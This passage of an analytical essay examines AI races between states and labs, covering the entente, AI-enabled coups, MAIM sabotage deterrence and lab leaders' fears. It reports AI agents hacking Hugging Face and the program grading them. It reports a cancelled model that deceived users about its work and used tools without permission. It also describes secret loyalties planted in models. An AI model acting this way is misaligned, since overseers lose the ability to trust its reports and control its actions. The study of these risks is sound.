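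Unlike speeding up, keeping chips from China could raise democracy's chance of winning without raising the risk of disaster. If the chance rises to 80 per cent and the risk stays at 10 per cent, the expected value rises from 0.72 to 0.81. Amodei argues that democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully, which would lower the risk as well. He calls blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action.

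Altman puts more weight on building data centres and spreading American AI to friendly countries. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* points out that each man's remedy suits his company. The two agree that an autocratic victory would be dangerous but favour different policies, so that belief alone does not determine whether a government should speed up development, export the technology or withhold it.

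### If nobody controls the winner

The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner is better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either finishes. He thinks AGI is a suicide race because researchers will probably learn to build it before they learn to control it. He also thinks an entente would almost guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then cut corners. If this pushed the risk of disaster to 90 per cent, racing would be worth at most 0.1 in the example, even if democracy were certain to win.

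Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, as fast as safety standards allow. Countries already regulate medicines and aircraft for their own benefit, and he expects them to do the same for AI. A company that wanted to build AGI would have to give quantitative evidence that it was safe, as jet engine makers must. The United States and China could later align their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

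Amodei accepts that misalignment is a real danger, but denies that theory shows it is inevitable or even probable. He also thinks that if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. The second argument is only a partial answer to Tegmark, because Chinese leaders who shared his view of the technology would have their own reasons to stop. But if they didn't share it, American restraint would leave the world exposed to a Chinese disaster.

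A supporter of racing could also argue that the risk depends on who builds the AI. Suppose an American victory at a careful pace carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster and a Chinese victory 30 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of an American victory, the total risk is 15 per cent. If racing raises that chance to 80 per cent, the total stays at 15 per cent even if the risk from an American victory rises to about 11 per cent. So even somebody with no preference between the two governments might want America to hurry a little. But these figures assume that China would be much more careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected democracies to mind a disaster more than autocracies do. That is a reasonable guess, but we can infer little from it about companies competing inside a democracy.

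One commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the dispute depended on whether losing control of AI was a greater danger than lasting authoritarianism. He recalled that Amodei put the chance of doom at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that Amodei put the chance of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. The second range is only a guess, but it helps explain how intelligent people can disagree so much. If enmity is 0.9 and a careful pace carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, then racing that raises democracy's chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent is worth a disaster risk of up to 43 per cent. If racing raises that chance only from 90 to 95 per cent, the limit is 14 per cent.

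In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, anyone should assume the United States would still control it. This is a serious problem for the argument, and Katzke and Futerman had already raised it against an American Manhattan Project for AI.

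### If the winning democracy stops being one

A democracy could win the race and keep control of its AI, but then stop being a democracy. Forethought examined this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. In such a coup, a small group uses AI it controls to seize power, whereas in the usual AI takeover scenario, a misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself. Forethought considers the risk of a coup comparable in importance to that of an AI takeover and much more neglected.

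A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- Developers could give a model a secret loyalty. If the model helped to design later systems, including military ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack the systems of anyone who might resist.

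Racing could make all of these easier. A government in a hurry may put the best AI in one secret project, let fewer people inspect it, and give military work to AI systems before anybody has tested whom they obey.

The chance that a democracy wins therefore matters less than the chance that it wins and remains a democracy. In the main example, racing raises the chance of a democratic victory from 60 to 80 per cent. But if a winning democracy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship when it was careful and a 30 per cent chance when it raced, racing raises the chance of a lasting democratic victory only from 54 to 56 per cent. If a home-grown dictatorship is as bad as a foreign one, the highest disaster risk worth accepting at an enmity of 0.5 then falls from 20 per cent to about 11.

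Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, and suggests that a court or legal panel might control an off switch for those used abroad. He would also stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk, and give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

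These rules would make a coup harder. But they would also restrict the people who have to adopt them, and a government that believes it is losing a race could justify delaying them. Amodei writes that some older safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. Critics cited by The Decoder point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps the American immigration agency track migrants.

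Other critics doubt that the race is democratic even now. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The journalist Garrison Lovely answered in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that nobody had voted for companies to race towards AGI and that people would not do so if asked. He was guessing how people would vote. Americans do elect a government that could stop the companies, so they have some control, though very indirect.

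Much of what makes a democracy good for its own citizens does not automatically extend to foreigners. About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote there, so an American government with a decisive strategic advantage would rule or protect them without answering to them. Britain had an elected parliament while it governed India, but Indians had no say in choosing it. A democracy may still be a better winner than an autocracy, because its courts, newspapers and voters can object to what it does abroad.

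### How the Chinese government describes the stake

Chinese officials describe the danger as monopoly. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation.

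Amodei's entente is almost exactly the kind of group that Beijing condemned a year earlier. He presents it as a defence against tyranny, but a Chinese official could describe it as an attempt by rich countries to keep everyone else dependent on them.

These statements are good evidence of how China wants other governments to see the matter, but weak evidence of what it would do with a lead, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has an obvious reason to favour equal access. Amodei points to what the party has done at home, including its use of AI surveillance in the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. That record gives Chinese citizens a strong reason to fear the party having more capable AI, but it is weaker evidence that the party plans to govern other countries.

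A government's intentions can change once it has the power to act on them, which gives cautious Americans a reason to worry about China and Chinese planners a reason to worry about America. Uncertainty about China's aims should still affect the calculation. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that China would use a decisive lead to dominate other countries, which would justify an enmity of 0.9, and a 70 per cent chance that it would mostly leave them alone, which would justify 0.1. The average is 0.34. In the main example, the highest disaster risk worth accepting is then about 17 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for somebody who is certain that China would dominate other countries.

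### Why a rival would resist

Amodei treats 1991 as a triumph of democracy, but the Chinese Communist Party sees it as the year its Soviet counterpart lost power. He also suggests that autocracy may be an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A party leader who read this would have good reason to think an American victory would end his party's rule, and the more firmly he believed it, the more risk he would take to prevent it.

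The effect appears when both governments can choose their pace. In this example, the risk of disaster is still 10 per cent if both countries are careful, but 15 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. America's chance of winning is 60 per cent if both choose the same pace, 80 per cent if it races alone and 40 per cent if China races alone. China's chance is the remainder, and each country feels the same enmity towards the other. The table gives the expected value of each outcome.

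| | America, enmity 0.1 | China, enmity 0.1 | America, enmity 0.5 | China, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Only America races | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Only China races | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Both race | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

At an enmity of 0.1, each country does better by being careful, whatever the other does. At 0.5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The technology is the same in both cases, which differ only in how much each country fears the other's victory. Officials who describe a rival's political system as a mortal threat can therefore help create the race they say they have to win.

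Amodei's 2026 plan would give other countries less reason to fear losing the race than the original entente, if they believed what it offered. Members of the coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs, countries with different political systems could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would belong. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese Communist Party could join only by giving up some of the tools it uses to govern. The coalition would also aim to "contain and outcompete" governments that refused.

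Altman saw "no third option" in 2024, but by February 2026 he had become more wary of any single winner. According to Business Today (2026), he argued that concentrating advanced AI in one company or nation could create long-term global risks. A coalition might avoid that danger if its members could restrain the United States, but they would have little power to do so if most of the chips, models and weapons were American.

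## 2025 and 2026: preventive attack and sabotage between states

A government that fears a rival's victory can speed up its own AI programme or try to slow the rival's. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, whether by sabotage, cyberattack or armed force. The 2013 model left such attacks out. This was reasonable for companies, because sabotaging a competitor is a crime and a company that loses a race to AGI can still sell other products. But a government that expects to lose its independence may prefer almost any alternative.

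A few writers had mentioned the possibility of preventive attack before 2025. James Miller, for example, wrote a scene in which a president bombs Chinese laboratories. Rendall and colleagues, citing Bostrom's 2014 book, argue that states have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion would make such a war more likely.

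In *Beyond MAD?* (2018), Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy included states, companies and rogue groups as racers. They argued that mutually assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which anyone who attacks can expect a devastating reply, would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe once states had AGI. But they described states using AGI to attack, for instance, a rival's economy or power grid, rather than states attacking a project to build AGI.

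In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that participating countries should be willing to enforce this agreement to stop racing by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a national strategy centred on sabotage. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also recommends keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and staying competitive with China. Most debate about the paper has focused on its theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

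The theory starts with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everybody else if it keeps control of the system, but if it loses control, the system may threaten everybody, including the rival. Either risk gives the state a reason to stop the project, so its leaders can agree to do so even if some fear conquest and others fear misalignment.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. Governments begin by spying on each other's projects. They can go on to covert sabotage of a model's training, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A rival that takes an early step seriously can back down before the next.

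The paper both predicts and recommends this arrangement. Its authors expect powerful states to sabotage any project that threatens their survival, and think that a state expecting this will not try to dominate the others. They also want governments to make the stand-off more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe several ways to do so:

- Governments make the steps of the ladder clear in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited warning for the start of a war.
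- They discuss their red lines, meaning the kinds of AI work that would provoke sabotage. The main candidate is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.
- They avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see a bid for dominance.
- They gradually add inspections and technical checks, so that they depend less on spies.

### What an attack would be worth

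Suppose that a government sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival achieving dominance, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 40. An attack that works half the time would reduce this to 20, a gain of 20 before counting the attack's other consequences. The government should therefore attack only if the expected loss from escalation is less than 20. If a war would mean a loss of 500, for example, the chance of starting one would have to be below 4 per cent.

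Milder attacks are less likely to work but also less likely to start a war. In an example with invented numbers, a war would be a loss of 200. A cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the rival and a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. For a missile strike, those chances are 80 per cent and 30 per cent. The table gives the net gain from each attack.

| Rival's chance of dominance | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
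|---|---|---|
| 40% | +6 | −28 |
| 70% | +12 | −4 |
| 90% | +16 | +12 |

The cyberattack is the better choice in every row, which is why the ladder begins with milder steps. But if the cyberattack has failed and the rival's chance of dominance is 90 per cent, a missile strike is better than doing nothing. Governments are therefore most likely to escalate when they think they are about to lose.

A state may gain from attacking a rival's project even if the threat of attack would not deter the rival from pursuing it. Suppose the project costs the rival 10 and gives it a 40 per cent chance of a dominance worth 100. The project's expected value to the rival is 30 if nobody attacks, and 10 if the rival is certain to face sabotage that works half the time, so the rival should still go ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 75 per cent of the time to make the expected value negative, or more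 than about 89 per cent of the time if the chance of dominance were 90 per cent.

David Abecassis makes a similar objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, which is a weak threat against a state that expects to win permanent security. To deter such a state, a rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on other targets, and this makes a wider war more likely. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr noted that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme voluntarily as it does if a rival wrecks it.

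Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can help even if it does not stop the project. A state that expects sabotage must spend money and effort on protection, and it may avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a good argument that sabotage would slow a race, which is a much more modest aim than preventing anyone from winning it.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

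The name MAIM invites comparison with MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that AI deterrence lacks most of them. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

| What helps deterrence | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when to act |
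| Warning | Governments can see missiles coming | A project may be secret, and outsiders may misjudge its progress |
| Knowing who attacked | The source is clear | An attacker may be able to disguise itself |
| Ability to strike back | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack by advanced AI |
| A reliable counterattack | It would almost certainly do enormous damage | The rival may repair its project or move it |
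| Control of the technology | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape its developers |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the consequences | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these features matter only for retaliating after an attack, as a state would under MAD. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival can dominate it, so it does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. The saboteur also does not need to be identifiable, because sabotage sets a project back no matter who carries it out.

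Their second point is only half right, because anonymous sabotage can delay a project but is a poor warning. The escalation ladder depends on each side understanding the other's signals, and a government that does not know who ruined its training run cannot tell whose red line it crossed. It might blame the wrong country or its own engineers.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM's main flaw is its reliance on striking first. He contends that peace between the superpowers during the Cold War depended on neither being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM keeps both permanently ready to launch one.

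Tan puts the nuclear side of the contrast into a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability *π* of destroying the enemy's weapons, which is worth *V* to the attacker. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. Ignoring the cost of preparing the strike, it pays only if

*V* > *D*(1 − *π*)/*π*.

If *π* is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than nine times *D*, the damage from retaliation. More destructive weapons raise *D* and make a first strike less attractive. Tan sees no equivalent deterrent in an AGI race, because whoever comes second would have nothing left to retaliate with.

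The case for preventive attack assumes that AGI would let a state neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a state with AGI could neither reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons nor build a perfect defence against them, because it could not test its plan under real conditions and the enemy could use decoys and other countermeasures. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would still have its nuclear deterrent, so a state that feared losing would have much less reason to start a war.

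But in the same collection, Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Officials in Beijing and Washington would therefore have to believe Fearon's argument before it could make them safer.

### Knowing when to act

A government that plans to attack at the last moment has to know when that moment has come. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a model's abilities from outside. The MIRI essay points out that even developers find it hard to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can add to its abilities after training.

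A state could also take many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing". Rendall and colleagues think the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, but no government is publicly known to have attacked a foreign lab because of it.

Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters say states can use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is effective only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspections to know that.

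Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without an exact threshold for a response. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Abecassis notes that others think superintelligence could emerge too quickly for a response.

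The comparison with infrastructure is less reassuring than it looks, because everybody notices a power cut, but a lab could move from AI-assisted research to research run by AI without any visible event. Vague red lines are probably enough to make a rival cautious, but they are a poor guide for deciding whether to destroy a data centre.

### Whether sabotage would work, and whether it would lead to war

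The most capable models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say these data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Many labs have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. On this view, a determined state could badly damage almost any current project.

Among the RAND critics, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Abecassis cites the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached.

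These claims are compatible. It may be easy to interrupt one lab's work but very hard to destroy a country's AI industry. A few months' delay is useful to a state that can catch up or negotiate an agreement in that time, but much less useful to a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

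War is the main danger of MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar statements to show that vague threats can deter, but such statements also count against MAIM, because they might deter China from attacking an American AI project. China might also doubt that an attack would work, and the United States might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff.

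Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried more about the attacks that would take place. With both sides searching for signs of a breakthrough, a mistake could start a war. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They argue that a state trying to dominate everybody is the aggressor, and that a state sabotaging the attempt is defending itself. They are right that governments could attack AI projects even if nobody had written a theory of such attacks. But a theory can influence what armed forces prepare for and what officials consider normal, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect states to become more accepting of these attacks.

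Their example of pre-emption is American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike China, however, Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. At present, officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about misalignment but also less likely to start a war over superintelligence.

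### How likely an attack is

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

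Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that events follow MAIM's prediction. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they show where the theory can fail. The same figures give about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This outcome includes continued racing under sabotage as well as war.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out conditions that push states towards preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies these conditions to three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

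On this view, the greater danger comes from the leading state, whereas in the usual account of MAIM the state that is behind attacks the leader. A state that already has AGI might expect to win with few losses, and it would have a lead to protect. If so, preventing a monopoly on superintelligence would matter for peace even if the country that built it first had no plans for conquest.

Like the formal models, Delaney's argument treats the United States as a single decision-maker. In practice, a Chinese threat would have to frighten the American government, which would then have to restrain its labs. Abecassis thinks fear of losing could instead lead a government to let its companies carry on.

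### Theft and sabotage in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how such a conflict might develop month by month. Chinese spies steal the weights of the best model built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The president responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, but the project has cut its computers off from outside networks, so the attacks do little immediate damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and American officials later consider attacking Chinese data centres.

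The theft matters most when OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system is misaligned. China is only a few months behind, so the people in charge have to choose between slowing down to investigate and protecting a small lead. In one ending they continue and AI eventually kills everyone, and in the other they slow down and keep control. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely these events are. But it connects war and a careless race, two dangers that the models usually separate, because a stolen AI system makes both more likely.

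Experts have also played out the scenario as a tabletop exercise, with people acting as governments and companies. Abecassis reports in the MIRI essay that the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, both there and in a similar exercise called *Superintelligence Rising*. The sabotage slowed each side's work, but he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop it. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game do not face the consequences of a war. The result still resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's mathematical model.

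### Vulnerable or well-protected projects

Much of the RAND work after 2025 recommends making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States would also watch foreign programmes closely, keep pace in AI and spread out its data centres so that no attack could cripple them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient.

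MAIM's supporters recommend nearly the opposite, because deterrence by sabotage only works if rivals can damage each other's projects. Delaney points out that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want labs to reach the highest level of security, which people worried about stolen weights are asking for. Such a person might also want data centres built far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Few presidents would tell voters that they were leaving the country's most valuable industry open to Chinese attack for the sake of peace.

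*Against racing to AGI* identifies a danger in heavily protecting an AI project. If hackers and saboteurs can no longer reach the project, a rival can threaten it only with missiles, which would be a more dangerous escalation.

Which advice is better depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps over a long period, so that no single moment gives either country the chance to dominate. In that case, good protection leaves little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI systems doing their own research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, heavy protection could provoke an attack, as Katzke and Futerman warned.

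Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by METR and OpenAI into a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to restrain them. If agents hacked a foreign data centre in the same way, the host government could easily mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Rendall and colleagues also warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that its defences no longer worked. Both that state and its opponent might then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

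### Does the threat slow the race?

Sabotage slows AI development because the victim has to repair the damage and spend more on protection. *Against racing to AGI* does not count mutual deterrence as racing, since both sides end up going more slowly. But Mazarr points out that the threat of sabotage can also give a state a reason to hurry, because it may be able to block an attack if it reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes.

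An invented example shows when each effect outweighs the other. Suppose a government can build superintelligence carefully in 12 months, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, or rush and finish in 6 months, with a 30 per cent risk. If nobody attacks, the careful plan is more likely to succeed, so the government should choose it.

Now suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of ending its project each month. The careful plan has a 54 per cent chance of lasting the 12 months it needs, and a 49 per cent chance of succeeding overall. The rushed plan needs only 6 months and has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding, so the threat of attack has made it rational to rush.

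But if the rival attacks mainly when it sees a project rushing, the careful project might face only a 1 per cent risk of attack each month. It would then succeed about 80 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the rushed one, so the same threat becomes a reason for caution.

The threat of attack therefore slows a race only if the leader believes going slowly will make an attack less likely. This gives MAIM's supporters a good reason to tie sabotage to the riskiest research instead of to AI progress in general. Such a policy also requires the rival to tell careful work from reckless work, and to leave a careful project alone even when that project might win. Neither the United States nor China can now count on the other to do this, so an open threat to attack would more likely make them hurry and hide their work.

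## 2023 to 2026: whether state leaders fear misalignment as lab leaders did

The 2013 race model assumes that every team knows how much danger it adds by dropping a precaution, and knows that a disaster would ruin it along with everyone else. Without that knowledge, no team would take any precautions. The assumption fit OpenAI's founders, who worried about the dangers of AI in their 2017 emails. Presidents and generals may judge the danger differently, and those who doubt it will cut more corners.

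### What doubt does to a race

In the no-information version of the model with two racers, each racer might estimate the chance of disaster at only a fraction *b* of its true value. If the true chance is 40 per cent and *b* is 0.5, each racer puts it at 20 per cent.

The calculation works as before, with two changes. Taking the win from a rival is now worth *e* times the chance of success that the racer expects, which is 1 − *b*(1 − *s*). And when the racer lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, it sees an expected loss of only *bε*/*n*, because it overlooks some of the danger it adds. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, and the true risk of disaster is

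1 − *s* = 1/*b* − *µ*/(*en*),

or 100 per cent if that is more than 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.5.

| Share of the danger both racers believe in | Risk at *µ* = 0.5: expected / actual | Risk at *µ* = 1: expected / actual |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| 90% | 55% / 61% | 10% / 11% |
| 80% | 60% / 75% | 20% / 25% |
| 70% | 65% / 93% | 30% / 43% |
| 60% | 60% / 100% | 40% / 67% |

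When *µ* is 1, racers who understand the danger take every precaution. If both underestimate the danger by a fifth, they run a 25 per cent risk of disaster. Each expects a 20 per cent risk and accepts it for the chance of winning.

The racers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one sees all of it and the other sees none. The sceptic takes no precautions, because it thinks they would slow it down and bring no benefit. The believer knows that a victory for the sceptic means disaster, so it can benefit only if it wins and its own AI is safe. Its chance of winning at safety level *s* is (1 − *s*/*µ*)²/2. Multiplying this by *s* gives its chance of winning safely, which is highest when *s* is *µ*/3.

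If *µ* is 1, the believer therefore cuts its safety level from 1 to a third, although it is just as afraid as before. The risk of disaster is about 93 per cent. A total sceptic is an extreme case, and even a sceptic needs an AI that works well enough to use. But persuading one government of the danger may do little good if its rival remains unconvinced.

### Lab leaders who were afraid and kept going

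In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who worried only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could also have signed it.

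None of the three companies stopped building more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compared studying their alignment risks to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the work of building its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He described those agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its members for the group and tried to hack the program grading its performance. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. This is a fear of misalignment, since nobody had told the agents to attack.

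Amodei wanted companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and hoped to gain that time without giving up America's lead. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis agreed publicly, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace of AI development.

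Lab leaders did not agree about the danger either. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down talk of runaway AI and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products.

OpenAI soon gave up something for safety. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, describes two faults that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found serious enough to stop the release:

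- The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done.
- It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult work without help, so OpenAI was holding back a product that customers would probably have wanted. This is much better evidence of concern than a signature. But an unreliable agent can drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so OpenAI could have made this choice without fearing extinction.

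OpenAI also stayed in the race after the decision. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Zeff reports that OpenAI turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

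Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry that September. According to The Times of Israel, he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their work might wipe out humanity before 2030, and he accused both companies of recklessly racing anyway. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. A slower race would benefit the leading company, but Amodei would also have reason to call for one if he feared the technology.

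In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that he was not stopping because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but that he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Belief in the danger can therefore make a racer more careful without making it leave the race, as in the 2013 model.

### Four fears that officials can have

A politician who calls AI dangerous may have any of several dangers in mind, and most of them are no reason to slow down.

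| Fear | What goes wrong | Obvious response | Does it call for slowing one's own project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend | Hold models back until they are safe | Yes |
| Misuse | Terrorists, criminals or enemies use AI to do harm | Restrict who can use the best models | Not if the models stay secret |
| A rival's lead | Another country gains power over one's own | Build faster, or slow the rival | No |
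| Losing command of weapons | A machine fires without a leader's decision | Keep people in charge of firing | No |

Fear of misuse can even speed up a race between states. A government that expects enemies to attack with AI will want better AI for its own defence. It may also be glad to keep dangerous models off the market while its army and intelligence services use them.

### From Bletchley to Paris

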